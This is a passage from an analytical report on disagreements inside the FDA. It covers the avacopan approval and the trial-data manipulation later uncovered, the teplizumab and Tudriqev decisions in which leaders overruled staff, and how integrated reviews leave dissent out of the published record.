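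ChemoCentryx amended its application in July, and the FDA approved the drug on October 7. In the approval package's *NDA Multi-Disciplinary Review and Evaluation*, the clinical and statistical teams still recommended a complete response, although MDedge's report of the approval suggested that the amendment had answered the regulators' questions.

The reviewers accepted that avacopan had beaten prednisone at week 52, but they found the result too weak to support approval by itself. FDA draft guidance would generally let a company rely on one large trial only if the effect was "statistically very persuasive". In ADVOCATE, the benefit seemed to come from the patients on rituximab, who received no maintenance treatment after the first course. Their rate of sustained remission was 15 percentage points higher with avacopan. Patients on cyclophosphamide did receive maintenance treatment, as they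 would in ordinary practice, and their difference was 3 points, with a confidence interval from 15 points worse to 21 points better. The reviewers warned that subgroup results are imprecise, but they still could not tell a doctor whether to use avacopan instead of maintenance treatment, alongside it or only at the start.

They also reran the analysis using the treating doctors' scores instead of the committee's, and the superiority at week 52 disappeared. The treating doctors more often recorded persistent vasculitis, which the trial's version of the score did not count.

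The reduction in steroid use did not convince the reviewers either. In the first 26 weeks, 86% of the avacopan patients took some glucocorticoid, though at lower doses on average. The prednisone group took more mainly because the protocol required it, so the difference was weak evidence of how well avacopan controlled the disease. Two earlier small trials did not strengthen the case for avacopan, and in one the standard prednisone group had the most remissions. The reviewers also counted four cases of liver injury that avacopan had probably or very likely caused, among only 166 patients who had taken it for up to a year. They wanted a second trial and thought one was ethical and feasible.

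Nikolay Nikolov, the division director, worked from the same figures. He conceded that the trial had not shown how best to use the drug, but he thought the FDA could still find that it worked. ADVOCATE had met both of its main goals on an established measure. Of the patients on avacopan, 14.5% never reached remission or relapsed, compared with 24.4% on prednisone. He thought that a large, multinational trial "with procedures in place to ensure trial quality" was less open to bias, and that a rare and life-threatening disease justified some flexibility. He recommended a narrower approval than ChemoCentryx had asked for, as an addition to standard treatment, with a required safety study and a commitment to collect more efficacy data. Julie Beitz, the office director, agreed and approved the drug.

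### What a shareholder lawsuit turned up

In a Federal Register notice on April 30, 2026, CDER described what it had later learned from a shareholder lawsuit. The suit, filed in the same month as the committee meeting, accused ChemoCentryx of securities fraud. In May 2025 the plaintiffs filed a report by their expert witness, Marc Walton. CDER then demanded documents from Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, and Amgen's reply confirmed the main facts. The judge had meanwhile dismissed the suit without addressing Walton's allegations.

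After checking the trial data and locking the database, the company's contractor revealed on November 5, 2019 which drug each patient had taken. Three days later Pirow Bekker, the chief medical officer, received the first results. The p-value for sustained remission at week 52 was 0.1025, so the trial had failed on the outcome that the FDA required. Bekker wrote to Huibin Yue, the director of biostatistics, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here". A check of the remission records found no errors.

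Bekker and Yue then searched the unblinded data for patients they thought the committee had wrongly classed as not in remission. They picked nine, six on avacopan and three on prednisone. None of the prednisone patients could have changed the week 52 comparison, because two had left the trial early and the third had taken too much glucocorticoid. On November 13 a consultant recalculated the result as if five of the avacopan patients had been in sustained remission, and it became statistically significant. The next day the nine cases went to the committee's chair, who did not know which drug each patient had taken. He reclassified five avacopan patients, the same number, as in sustained remission. The company locked the database again on November 20 and submitted only the second analysis.

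The reviewers nearly found this out in December 2020. Suspecting that ChemoCentryx might have written its analysis plan after seeing results, they asked the company when it had unblinded the trial, and it gave only the November 20 date. Unlike in the celecoxib case, the reviewers had no more complete data than the journal that published the trial. That journal, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, retracted the paper only in June 2026, at the request of two authors who had not known about the nine patients.

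### Refusal, proposal and reply

According to MedPage Today's *FDA vs. Amgen* (2026), the FDA raised the nine patients' cases with Amgen on January 16, 2026, and asked the company to withdraw the drug voluntarily. BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos* reported that Amgen refused on January 28. The dispute became public in early February.

On March 31 the FDA warned doctors about liver injury. CDER had found 76 cases with a possible or probable link to avacopan. Of these patients, 54 were hospitalized and eight died. Seven patients had vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the ducts that drain the liver disappear, a condition that was unexpected when the FDA approved the drug.

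The formal proposal followed in April, on two legal grounds. CDER argues that there is no longer substantial evidence that avacopan works, and that the application contained untrue statements of material fact about when the company locked, unblinded and analyzed the data. CDER also considers liver injury, though not as a separate ground, because without a proven benefit it sees nothing to weigh against that risk.

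In its reply of July 23, Amgen (2026) asks CDER to drop the proposal and, failing that, asks for judgment in its favor or a hearing. On the first ground, it argues that the law requires CDER to weigh all the evidence, including observational studies of patients treated since 2021, and that re-judging the nine patients followed the protocol. On the second, it argues that CDER has not identified any untrue statement and that the regulations did not require the information CDER says was missing. But according to UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, Amgen conceded that ChemoCentryx's conduct would not have fitted Amgen's own approach and that nobody had told the FDA about it.

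Amgen also paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge every patient's outcome again without knowing who had taken which drug. According to RheumNow, Duke found sustained remission at week 52 in 61.4% of avacopan patients and 52.4% of prednisone patients, a gap of nine percentage points. Avacopan was no worse than prednisone, but it no longer met the test for superiority. Five patients are about 3% of the avacopan group, so the analysis that ChemoCentryx withheld must have shown a gap of roughly eight to ten points, compared with 12.5 points in the one it submitted. Duke's result is therefore much closer to the withheld analysis than to the one the FDA relied on.

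The Commissioner will decide whether to hold a hearing and then whether to withdraw the approval. Amgen can keep selling avacopan in the meantime, and its sales of the drug rose 36% to $150 million in the second quarter (Amgen, 2026). The European Union revoked its authorization in August (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). Britain stopped new prescriptions in September and plans to revoke its authorization by March 2027 (BioSpace, *Tavneos no longer available for new patients in UK*). The American case was still open in late October, according to UA.News. An acting commissioner may make the decision. In December Sara Brenner was about to take over from another acting commissioner, and some analysts expect no permanent one for the rest of the president's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

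### Were the dissenters right?

| | Reviewers in 2021 | CDER in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did avacopan beat prednisone at week 52? | Yes, but not persuasively enough for one trial | It never did |
| Main objection | Nothing else backed the result up, and its use in practice was unclear | Staff who had seen the results chose patients for re-judging |
| Remedy | A second trial before approval | Withdrawal, because no reanalysis can repair the trial |
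| Liver injury | Four probable or very likely cases in the trial | 76 possible or probable cases, eight deaths |

The reviewers' recommendation cannot show that they had detected the problem. If ChemoCentryx had done nothing wrong and its first analysis had given a p-value of 0.0132, they would have seen the same figures and could have written the same review, though nobody would be quoting it in 2026. In fact, they accepted the claim that CDER now calls false.

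CDER's discovery that ChemoCentryx had got around the trial's quality procedures damages the directors' case more directly, because Nikolov had counted those procedures as a reason to trust the trial. CDER now asserts that he would not have recommended approval if he had known, although the notice gives no reference for that. The claim is plausible, since a failed main outcome would have left him little basis for recommending approval.

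The reviewers' point about the treating doctors' scores comes closest to anticipating CDER's later finding. They warned that the result depended on who judged the patients, and CDER found that it depended on how one person judged five of them. But the reviewers attributed the gap between the doctors' and the committee's scores to lingering disease, and the gap affected both treatment groups about equally. The judgments in the nine cases depended mostly on steroid use and missing visits.

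The reviewers' best claim to vindication rests on slow enrollment in the required post-approval study and has little to do with the manipulation. Nikolov had thought the FDA could resolve the remaining doubts after approval, but as of Amgen's latest annual report, the study had enrolled only 21 of its planned 300 patients. The reviewers had wanted a second trial before approval, when the company would have needed its results to sell the drug. They had also named liver injury as a concern, but so had Nikolov, and that concern was the reason for the required study.

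Whether avacopan helps patients is still unsettled. A nine-point gap that fails the test for superiority is consistent with either a modest benefit or none, and the observational studies Amgen cites lack random assignment. If a good trial later showed a benefit, the directors would have approved a useful drug on a false result, and the reviewers would have been right to reject the evidence but wrong about the drug. One reopened approval is also a poor sample of disputed approvals, and it does not reverse the finding in the study of 174 approvals that disputed drugs had fewer later safety actions.

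### Did the dissent cause the reopening?

On February 4, BioCentury's *Asking Amgen to withdraw Tavneos, FDA revisits years-old data issue* (2026) presented the withdrawal request as a return to a question the advisory committee had already considered, and *US FDA Review Team Split On Amgen's Tavneos Years Before Withdrawal Request* (Sutter, 2026) returned to the reviewers' disagreement. But the committee had not known about the nine patients. CDER says it was alerted by Walton's report, which drew on company records that the FDA did not have.

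There may be a weaker, indirect link. The shareholders sued within weeks of the meeting at which FDA staff aired their doubts in public, and CDER mentions the two events together. If those doubts helped provoke the suit, publishing them unintentionally contributed to the discovery. The publication that helped would have been the May 2021 briefing papers, because the approval package, with the reviewers' final recommendation, did not yet exist.

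### What each side took from the file

In the notice, CDER uses the dissent to show how close the decision was. It cites the committee's split and notes that the primary review team had opposed approval even without knowing about the manipulation. This implies that the week 52 result was decisive.

Nikolov's explanation of why he overrode the reviewers probably matters more to the legal case. To withdraw approval for an untrue statement, CDER has to show that the statement concerned a material fact. Nikolov's written reasons included the superiority at week 52 and the trial's quality procedures. CDER can therefore show what the decision was based on by citing a 2021 document, written before anyone at the agency knew of the problem. If he had signed the approval without explaining it, CDER would have to reconstruct his reasoning years later, and Amgen could fairly call that hindsight.

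Amgen quotes the same review for the opposite purpose. It cites the FDA's acknowledgment that patients had an "unmet need" for more treatments and for less toxic ones, and argues that this is still true. The page it cites comes from Nikolov's reasons for approval. Three pages earlier, the reviewers who opposed approval had written nearly the same sentence, then called further studies ethical, feasible and necessary. Amgen also argues that CDER accepted the drug's safety when it approved it. That argument relies on the directors' conclusions, because the reviewers had said they could not determine the balance of benefit and risk.

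The company also wants CDER to disclose fully how it decided to propose the withdrawal. The 2007 publication law does not cover the reviews behind a proposal to withdraw a drug, so if CDER's staff disagreed again in 2026, the public may not find out.

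## Teplizumab and Tudriqev, 2026: leaders overrule staff in opposite directions

Two other disagreements inside the FDA became public in 2026 because both ended in an approval. Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting director of CDER, held up a new use of the diabetes drug teplizumab (Tzield) that her review staff wanted to approve. At CBER, the staff wanted to reject the melanoma treatment Tudriqev for the third time, but more senior officials approved it. Leaders had also overruled staff to approve eteplirsen, Elevidys and avacopan. Outsiders rarely see an override like Høeg's, because when a leader is stricter than the staff there is usually no approval package.

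### The case for teplizumab

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin. Technology Networks' *FDA Approves Teplizumab for Children With Type 1 Diabetes* describes three stages. People in stage 2 have abnormal blood sugar but no symptoms, and people in stage 3 have symptoms and need insulin. Teplizumab is an antibody against T cells, the immune cells that do most of the damage. The FDA first approved it in 2022 for people in stage 2, because it delayed stage 3 by about 25 months. In July 2025, Sanofi's subsidiary Provention Bio applied to extend the approval to people who had recently reached stage 3.

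The application rested on PROTECT, a trial of 328 patients aged 8 to 17 who had been diagnosed within the previous six weeks. They received two 12-day courses of teplizumab or a placebo, about six months apart. The main outcome was the level of C-peptide, a fragment that the pancreas releases along with insulin, so its level shows how much insulin patients still make. After 78 weeks, the teplizumab group had kept significantly more C-peptide than the placebo group (a difference of 0.125 pmol/mL, p < 0.001). Insulin doses, blood sugar and episodes of low blood sugar also tended to favor the drug, but the trial was not designed to prove an effect on them. An earlier trial in stage 3 patients had failed on its main outcome and on C-peptide, and the program had stopped in 2010.

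According to FDA's *Approval Package* (2026), the review team accepted C-peptide as reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but conceded that the link between C-peptide and fewer complications came from observational studies. It therefore recommended accelerated approval, with a confirmatory trial that Sanofi must complete by June 2029. Sanofi had asked for approval for patients aged 8 and older, but the reviewers limited it to recently diagnosed patients aged 8 to 17, the group that PROTECT had studied.

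### The voucher council

In October 2025 the FDA told the company that it had picked teplizumab for the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, a pilot Commissioner Marty Makary created to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two. Neither the company nor the review division had asked for this, according to a memo by Michael Davis, Høeg's successor, that the FDA later posted. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) points out that this contradicts Makary's statement that review staff nominated the drugs.

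Staff presented voucher drugs to a council of senior officials, who voted on questions such as whether the benefits outweighed the risks. BioSpace reported that its members included the agency's chief medical and scientific officer and the directors of CDER and CBER. The commissioner chaired the council but was not supposed to vote on whether a drug was approvable.

The council discussed and voted on teplizumab on October 28, 2025, and on April 1 and April 8, 2026. BioSpace reported that the council favored approval, although Davis's account mentions the votes without giving the results. Høeg objected at all three meetings. Her first objection came about seven weeks before she became acting director of CDER on December 15, and before the staff had finished any of the specialist safety reviews that Davis lists.

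Meanwhile, the deadline for a decision had moved from January 21 to April 21. Davis attributed the delay to a major amendment from the company. BioSpace cited a Reuters story that the agency had delayed after finding reports of two seizures, a blood clot and a death. Both explanations could be true if the amendment contained the company's answers about those cases.

On April 9 Høeg told the review team, the deputy director of the office above it and the director of the Office of New Drugs that she could not approve the application. On April 21 the FDA told the company that it would miss the deadline so that it could hold an advisory committee meeting. The news outlet STAT reported the dispute in May, and Sanofi reportedly asked to leave the voucher program. On May 15, days after Makary resigned, the FDA removed Høeg. Her deputy, Davis, replaced her (Perrone, 2026, *FDA official who scrutinized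 COVID shots and antidepressants is out*). The FDA granted accelerated approval on June 12 without holding the meeting.

The voucher program's status is disputed. In November, BioSpace relayed a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that the FDA had shelved it. Companies could still apply, but their applications did not advance, and the agency had awarded no new vouchers since Makary left. Reuters also cited internal documents describing the council as dormant. An FDA spokesperson replied that work under the pilot was "ongoing" and that career staff were still reviewing drugs that already held vouchers. The two accounts are partly compatible, since staff can finish existing reviews without a council. Davis's statement that voucher applications went before the council "before May 2026" also suggests that council review, at least, has ended.

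### Høeg's reasons

According to Davis's memo, Høeg thought the risks of diabetic ketoacidosis, Epstein-Barr virus reactivation and cancer outweighed the benefit. STAT's unnamed sources had mentioned the virus and cancer. In *Grateful to have been part of meaningful work at the FDA*, a post written after her dismissal, Høeg cites the decision to call an advisory committee as evidence that the voucher program was not a "rubber stamp". She adds that nobody should have to sign off on something they are not comfortable with. In *FDA official Tracy Høeg fired after refusing to resign*, an interview with the journalist Demasi, she describes phone calls, text messages and pressure from above, and says that CDER did not give in when the evidence fell short. Neither account explains which teplizumab cases worried her or where she thought the staff had gone wrong.

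All three headings were open to dispute. Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that occurs when the body runs short of insulin. NCHR, a nonprofit health research center, testified to an FDA committee in 2021 that 18 patients on teplizumab had developed it, compared with one on placebo. People with type 1 diabetes often develop ketoacidosis anyway (about 7% of American child patients do each year), and the FDA's reviewers examined each case and thought the drug was an unlikely cause.

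Some European assessors looked at similar evidence and still wanted a warning about ketoacidosis. In a dissent that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published with its assessment of the drug, they counted 21 cases among everyone treated with teplizumab, or 2.1%. They agreed that the cases had familiar triggers and that their timing made a direct effect less likely. But they wanted a warning because the main trial was small, ketoacidosis can kill, and a drug meant to alter the course of a disease might have delayed effects. This is a reasoned case against the FDA staff's reading. Høeg may have held the same view, but she did not write it down. The American label has no separate warning about ketoacidosis.

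The Epstein-Barr virus infects most people and then lies dormant. Teplizumab lowers the number of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that keep the virus in check, so the virus can become active again and occasionally cause a dangerous overgrowth of those cells. The PROTECT trial had no serious cases. After the drug went on sale, doctors sent in five reports of serious infection or reactivation, and one of those patients needed treatment for the overgrowth. Another patient died within weeks of receiving the drug. The autopsy attributed the death to natural causes and nobody had diagnosed the virus, but the reviewers acknowledged that they could not rule out that it had contributed.

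The staff proposed keeping the drug away from patients with weak immune systems, testing everyone for active infection before treatment, and adding a boxed warning. Specialists in antiviral drugs and blood cancers also recommended stronger warnings. Høeg had been objecting since October, but that does not show that she prompted the boxed warning. The clinical review that proposed it was final on March 19, three weeks before she refused to approve the drug, and the cases themselves gave the staff plenty of reason to propose it.

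The file shows that Høeg asked the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which monitors drugs already on sale, to look into a possible link between the drug and cancer. Staff there examined five cases and the published research and concluded that the available information could not directly link the drug to the tumors. Their report is dated April 14, five days after Høeg told the review team that she could not approve the drug. She may have seen a draft by then. If she hadn't, she refused approval before getting the findings she had requested, though she could still have used them at the advisory committee.

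### The memo for the record

Davis signed his memo at 1:03 p.m. on June 12, and the approval letter followed at 3:38 p.m. BioCentury reported on the memo five days later. Davis lists eight reviews and consultations he had read, summarizes their conclusions, and supports the team's "unanimous recommendation" to approve. He writes that Høeg provided no written review of the safety findings, the division's proposed label changes or the specialists' advice, and that his memo therefore does not discuss her side.

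He also points out that the division director or a deputy normally has the power to approve a new use of a drug already on the market. Mahtab Niyyati, an acting associate director in the division who had also been the cross-discipline team leader, eventually signed the approval. Høeg's refusal had therefore stopped a decision that the rules normally leave three levels below her. Ordinarily, the case would have reached her only on appeal, and the team was unanimous, so it had no reason to appeal. The voucher council included her in the discussion from the start.

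The criticism of Høeg's silence is fair, with some qualification. BioCentury described her as having repeatedly overruled career staff to "quash" the approval, but she had delayed it and had not issued a rejection. Officials usually write up their reasons when they take an action. She had arranged to ask outside experts first, and then lost her job and her computer on the same day. Even so, CDER expects its staff to put their views in the file, and she had written no review after more than six months of objections and a missed deadline. The omission is harder to excuse because she also writes that people should "stand by their work" and that she constantly asked review teams to speak up.

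Davis also explained that he dropped the committee meeting because none of the reviews had suggested that outside advice would be useful, and a meeting would take time and money from the agency and the company. Delay mattered more than usual here because patients lose their remaining insulin-producing cells fastest in the months around diagnosis. PROTECT enrolled only patients diagnosed within the previous six weeks, and the approval came more than seven weeks after the missed deadline, so a child diagnosed in mid-April would already have been outside that group. Dropping the meeting got the drug to patients sooner but left Høeg's objection untested, because a meeting would have forced her, or whoever spoke for her position, to present an argument that others could check.

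Days before Høeg's dismissal, Makary told CNBC that every decision to accept or reject a drug during his tenure had matched the primary review team's recommendation. This was true of teplizumab only because the FDA had not yet made a decision, two months after the review team had recommended approval.

### Tudriqev's single-arm trial

The staff reviewing Tudriqev took the opposite position. Tudriqev (vusolimogene oderparepvec) is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumors. Its maker, Replimune, intends it to kill the injected tumor and prompt the immune system to attack cancer elsewhere in the body. Patients receive it with nivolumab (Opdivo), an anti-PD-1 antibody that helps immune cells attack tumors. Replimune proposed it for adults with advanced melanoma that surgery could not remove and that had grown despite an anti-PD-1 drug.

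The FDA had rejected Tudriqev in July 2025 and again in April 2026, both times largely because of the IGNYTE trial. Høeg says she took no part in the Replimune decisions, which belonged to CBER. After the second rejection, the agency put the case to an advisory committee in July 2026. The review team still recommended a complete response letter because it found no adequate and well-controlled trial in the application, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA files reveal lingering concerns, contrasting views behind Replimune melanoma nod*, which quotes the published memos at length.

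The team's basic objection was that IGNYTE was a single-arm trial, so nobody could tell how the same patients would have done on another treatment. Replimune replied that giving a control group an anti-PD-1 drug alone would have been unethical because such drugs had already failed these patients, and several oncologists agreed. That is a good reason not to use that control group, but it doesn't rule out others. In IGNYTE-3, the confirmatory trial, Replimune is comparing Tudriqev plus nivolumab with whatever treatment the patient's doctor chooses.

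The reviewers also objected to how the investigators counted responses. Researchers normally choose certain tumors as targets before treatment and follow standard rules to decide whether these have shrunk or the disease has progressed. In IGNYTE, doctors could inject tumors again after the disease had progressed, and in some patients they injected every target tumor. The reviewers argued that this could inflate both the share of patients who responded and how long the responses seemed to last. If every target tumor has been injected with the virus, shrinkage shows that the treatment works on injected tumors but gives little evidence about its effect on tumors that doctors can't reach.

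Replimune tried to show a wider effect by comparing injected with uninjected tumors. The reviewers found that other factors could explain the results, that the company had used its own definition of a measurable tumor, and that it had run the analysis after seeing the main results. They also had doubts about the 23 patients the company counted as complete responders. Speakers at the committee meeting had cited responses lasting three years, but the reviewers could not verify them because Replimune had not submitted the data.

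### Why two senior offices approved it

The committee voted 10 to 3 that the results were evaluable and clinically meaningful, although its members did not think IGNYTE was a good trial. Hussein Tawbi, a melanoma specialist at MD Anderson Cancer Center, conceded the trial's flaws but pointed out that tumors had shrunk in patients with no other options, including some tumors that had not been injected.

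Asha Das, who directs CBER's Office of Clinical Evaluation, then recommended accelerated approval in a memo with her deputy. She argued that the disease was life-threatening, that existing treatments did not meet patients' needs, and that a randomized trial was already under way. Most importantly, she claimed that the effect was a clinically meaningful advance "even at its most conservative estimate". She was answering the reviewers directly, allowing for some inflation in the response rate but maintaining that the remaining benefit would still be worthwhile.

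The FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence, under Angelo de Claro, supported approval in its own memo. Its staff had also found problems with the trial's design, conduct and data integrity, but they gave weight to the committee's support and to speakers at the public hearing, and concluded that some patients with no alternative would accept substantial uncertainty. The center's former head, Richard Pazdur, was reportedly involved in the first rejection a year earlier.

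The reviewers and the officials who overruled them agreed about most of the flaws but disagreed about whether patients' need justified approval despite them. The staff held that the law requires an adequate trial before anyone weighs how badly patients need the drug, and wrote that unmet need alone cannot justify approval. They suggested using an interim analysis of tumor responses to get better evidence sooner. Das and de Claro treated the patients' situation as a reason to accept weaker evidence now, on condition that a better trial follows. BioSpace quotes the August 6 memo as granting approval with "full acknowledgment of the remaining uncertainties". The FDA also accepted the staff's narrower view that the drug might act on injected tumors but that Replimune had not shown an effect throughout the body.

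In an opinion piece for BioSpace, the physician Shahriar Minokadeh credited the committee's specialists with correcting errors in the staff's analysis. The staff's objections, the specialists' reply and the officials' reasons are public, so readers can check whether he is right. IGNYTE-3, whose main outcome is overall survival, had enrolled about a third of its patients by August and should report in 2030. Readers can then compare the result with Das's claim about the conservative estimate.

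### The two records compared

| | Teplizumab | Tudriqev |
|---|---|---|
| Review team | Unanimous for approval | For a third rejection |
| Who disagreed with the team | The acting center director | Two senior offices |
| Their reasons at the time | Spoken in meetings; no written review | Written in memos before or at approval |
| First official written account of those reasons | Her successor's memo, four weeks after she left | Their own memos |
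| Advisory committee | Høeg planned it, Davis cancelled it | Voted 10 to 3 in the drug's favor |
| Outcome | Accelerated approval, June 12 | Accelerated approval, August 6 |

Both files contain the staff's case in the staff's own words. For Tudriqev, the officials who overrode the staff also had to commit to their reasons before the outcome of the confirmatory trial was known, so they can't later claim to have relied on something else. Nikolov's reasons for approving avacopan were fixed in the same way, and they became evidence five years later.

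Høeg's objection never became a recorded dissent in this sense. The surviving account is a list of three risks compiled by Davis, who reversed her, with the staff's answer to each. Davis seems to have been careful, since he quotes nothing he could not support and admits that her side is missing. But he could not reconstruct how much weight she gave to a death that the autopsy attributed to natural causes, or whether she doubted C-peptide as well as the drug's safety. Anything she publishes now will have a different weakness, because she will know how the dispute ended and what Davis said about her.

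### If teplizumab had stayed blocked

If Høeg had kept her job and held the advisory committee meeting, the FDA would have published briefing papers, which would probably have shown both the staff's support for the drug and her concerns. If she had then rejected the drug, the argument would have been on the public record, but the FDA would have had no duty to publish the reviews themselves.

She could also have dropped the meeting and rejected the drug, or Sanofi could have withdrawn the application. The FDA has begun releasing some rejection letters, but a letter states the agency's position, and this one would not have had to mention that every reviewer disagreed with it. Outsiders would then have had STAT's unnamed sources and Makary's assurance, with no document to show which was right.

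Even after the approval, the dispute could have stayed hidden. The staff all agreed and Høeg had written nothing, so the reviews in the approval package might have shown no sign of an objection. Researchers who search published files for disagreements, as MacGregor and colleagues did, might then have recorded teplizumab as undisputed. They can count it correctly because Davis wrote his memo and the agency posted it.

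## Joint reviews and unpublished rejections: how dissent drops out of the record

Høeg's objection to teplizumab left almost no trace because she never wrote it down. But a reviewer who is willing to write one down can also end up without a published dissent. For wholly new drugs, CDER staff now write one joint document, the integrated review, which includes a separate review only if someone still disagrees at the end. When the FDA refuses a drug, it normally publishes no reviews.

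### One document in place of several

For many years each discipline wrote its own review, and the FDA posted them side by side. CDER then introduced a joint document, nicknamed the Unireview, in which each discipline still wrote its own section. The avacopan review seems to have been a Unireview, and it included a good deal of dissent. The clinical and statistical teams recommended against approval, and Nikolov explained in the same document why he disagreed.

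The integrated review, which the FDA announced in June 2019, goes further because staff organize it around issues instead of disciplines. For example, physicians and statisticians discuss a drug's failed trial together in one place. *Integrated assessments* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2024) reports that by September 2024 the FDA was using the format for new molecular entities, original biologics license applications and some applications for new uses, and planned to extend it to others.

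In slides for a public workshop, FDA divided the document into three parts and recommended lead authors for each:

| Part | Main contents | Lead authors | How staff should treat a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | The decision, the reasons, and the balance of benefit and risk | Signatory authority, division director, cross-discipline team leader or clinical reviewer | Outline major differences and give the final decision |
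| Interdisciplinary assessment | The main questions about efficacy and safety | Reviewers from each discipline | Describe differences on key issues and how the team dealt with them |
| Appendices | Detailed analyses and the drug's regulatory history | Project manager and reviewers | Add separate reviews by people who still disagree |

The FDA also gave staff an outline for writing about a contested issue. The clinical team presents its view, then the nonclinical team does the same, and the signatory authority explains which view they support and why. A reader could follow this more easily than by comparing several long reviews. If the dispute affects a significant part of the decision, such as the label, the follow-up studies or approval itself, the dissenter should also write a detailed review for the appendices.

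### Disagreements that end before the decision

Some of the people who use the files most worry about the rule on separate reviews. *CDER Wants YOU to Tell It How to Improve the Integrated Review* (Livornese, 2024), a post on a law firm's FDA blog, quotes a Federal Register notice under which the appendices contain separate reviews only from reviewers who "disagree with significant elements" of the first two parts or with the decision. Livornese concludes that the FDA would leave out differences that staff resolved before acting.

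Even if a settled disagreement doesn't appear in a separate review, it can survive as a few sentences in the joint document. At the time of the workshop, the FDA told staff to describe meaningful differences in the main text "even if resolved". But the co-authors, including those who won the argument, decide which differences were meaningful.

Suppose a statistician thinks early in a review that a drug's only large trial is too weak, but accepts approval four months later. A colleague may have found good supporting data, or everyone else in the meetings may have disagreed with her. In a separate review, she would have had to set out her analysis under her own name, and readers might find her doubts there even if she ended up supporting approval. In an integrated review, she might contribute two paragraphs to a section that five people edited, and readers could not tell why she changed her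 mind, or even that she had.

The older format also lost disagreements that reviewers settled before signing, so the change is one of degree, and it probably affects some disputes more than others. In the study of 174 approvals, disputes over the terms of approval were about three times as common as disputes over approval itself. A team can usually find a compromise on the wording of a label, but a reviewer who thinks the drug doesn't work has less room to compromise and is more likely to still disagree on the day of the decision. If so, the integrated review will preserve the most serious disputes better than the more common ones, but nobody seems to have checked this.

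### Why the FDA wanted a joint review

The FDA said it made the change mainly to improve clarity and teamwork and to reduce repetition. When each discipline wrote separately, several people described the same trials, and the repetition sometimes obscured the reasons for the agency's decision. Reviewers had also asked for more time to think and less editing and programming, so CDER gave the teams medical editors, who format the document, and clinical data scientists, who prepare standard safety tables.

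The agency's staff mostly liked the result. In the survey the FDA presented at the workshop, 72% of reviewers agreed that the new process made collaboration across disciplines effective, and 5% disagreed. Most reviewers (83%) also said they had enough time to think through the most important issues. Five of the six directors surveyed thought the final document was not missing anything important, and the sixth was neutral. One biostatistician reported more contact with clinical colleagues than in many previous years at the agency.

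These answers are reasonable evidence about teamwork but poor evidence about dissent. The FDA presented no result on whether reviewers in the minority felt free to file a separate review, and such a review would contradict the directors. Frequent early meetings also give staff more chances to settle their differences, so a process that works as intended should produce fewer separate reviews, whether or not the side that gave way was right.

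Still, joint writing might have helped the statisticians whom their colleagues left out of drafting the aducanumab briefing document. Co-authors are harder to exclude, and the statisticians' objections might have reached the clinical reviewers' text sooner.

### Objections from researchers and from industry

Matthew Herder and Peter Doshi drafted a public comment against the change, and 54 academics and researchers signed it. They warned that the loss of detail could harm systematic reviews of drugs, research on how the FDA approves them, and tools that help patients and doctors choose treatments. In their 2020 article, Herder and colleagues also doubted that clearer documents would reach prescribers, who have little time to read FDA reviews in any format. To inform prescribers, they preferred a Drug Facts Box, a short table of a drug's benefits and risks.

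The separate reviews often contain details that never appear in journal articles, such as parts of the trial protocol, the statistical analysis plan, the full list of outcomes and the FDA's own reanalysis of the company's data. The outsiders who corrected the published celecoxib result needed this kind of material. The FDA answered that each core discipline must still provide a detailed assessment, and that the appendices have space for supporting analyses. Whether that is enough depends on what teams include in those assessments and appendices.

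Livornese has used both formats and finds the newer one less detailed. Readers cannot always identify an individual reviewer's opinion, and sometimes they see a conclusion without the reasoning that persuaded the reviewer. She has also found mathematical errors in underlying reviews, which are harder to catch when the FDA publishes the result of a calculation but not the steps. Her interest is practical, since a company that knows how reviewers argued about one drug can prepare better for a similar question about its own.

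Industry as a whole was less hostile. The FDA received 15 detailed letters in response to its 2019 and 2020 requests for comment, and some companies praised the new document as easier to use. The main worries were lost data, less insight into the regulatory process, and "groupthink".

In *Comments on the Food and Drug Administration’s June 27, 2019, Federal Register* (2019), Public Citizen feared that minority views would fade if individual disciplines stopped producing their own reviews, and that a concern would disappear whenever the team judged it too minor for the joint document. In response to such comments, the FDA said it had further defined its guidelines for documenting differences of opinion.

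Public Citizen and Livornese often want different things from the FDA, but both would accept an integrated review if the agency also published the separate ones. Some drugs have no separate reviews, although Livornese thought publishing them would be easy because they "already exist".

### The review that nobody wrote

According to Herder and colleagues, the FDA first used the integrated format for dolutegravir/lamivudine (Dovato), an HIV drug it approved in 2019. The agency published no individual scientific reviews because its staff had written none, and the 2007 law covers only documents that exist. Herder and colleagues call this a "troubling loophole" that people had not noticed when the law passed.

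Public Citizen tested the point in court with erdafitinib (Balversa), a cancer drug also approved in 2019. The package contained one multidisciplinary review. In October 2019, Public Citizen filed a Freedom of Information Act request for any documents by individual reviewers that staff had used to write it. The FDA did not respond, and the group sued. The agency then said it had no such records, and the group dropped the case. The Act gives people access to records that an agency holds, but it doesn't require the agency to create any.

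Public Citizen treated Balversa as an early use of the new format because the FDA had posted the drug's reviews in May 2019, before announcing the change. Herder and colleagues claim that Dovato came first, which suggests that the Balversa document was a Unireview. If so, separate reviews had begun to disappear before the FDA introduced the integrated review, although readers of a Unireview could still see which discipline had written each section.

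Herder and colleagues also argue that the new format may be illegal. In their view, Congress assumed in 2007 that individual reviewers would write reviews, because the law it passed protected each finished review from alteration and required the summary to cover every discipline's conclusions. If so, an integrated review that gave only one overall assessment would break the law, and one that played down or omitted a disagreement might too. They also suggest that replacing individual reviews with a co-authored text could be a forbidden alteration.

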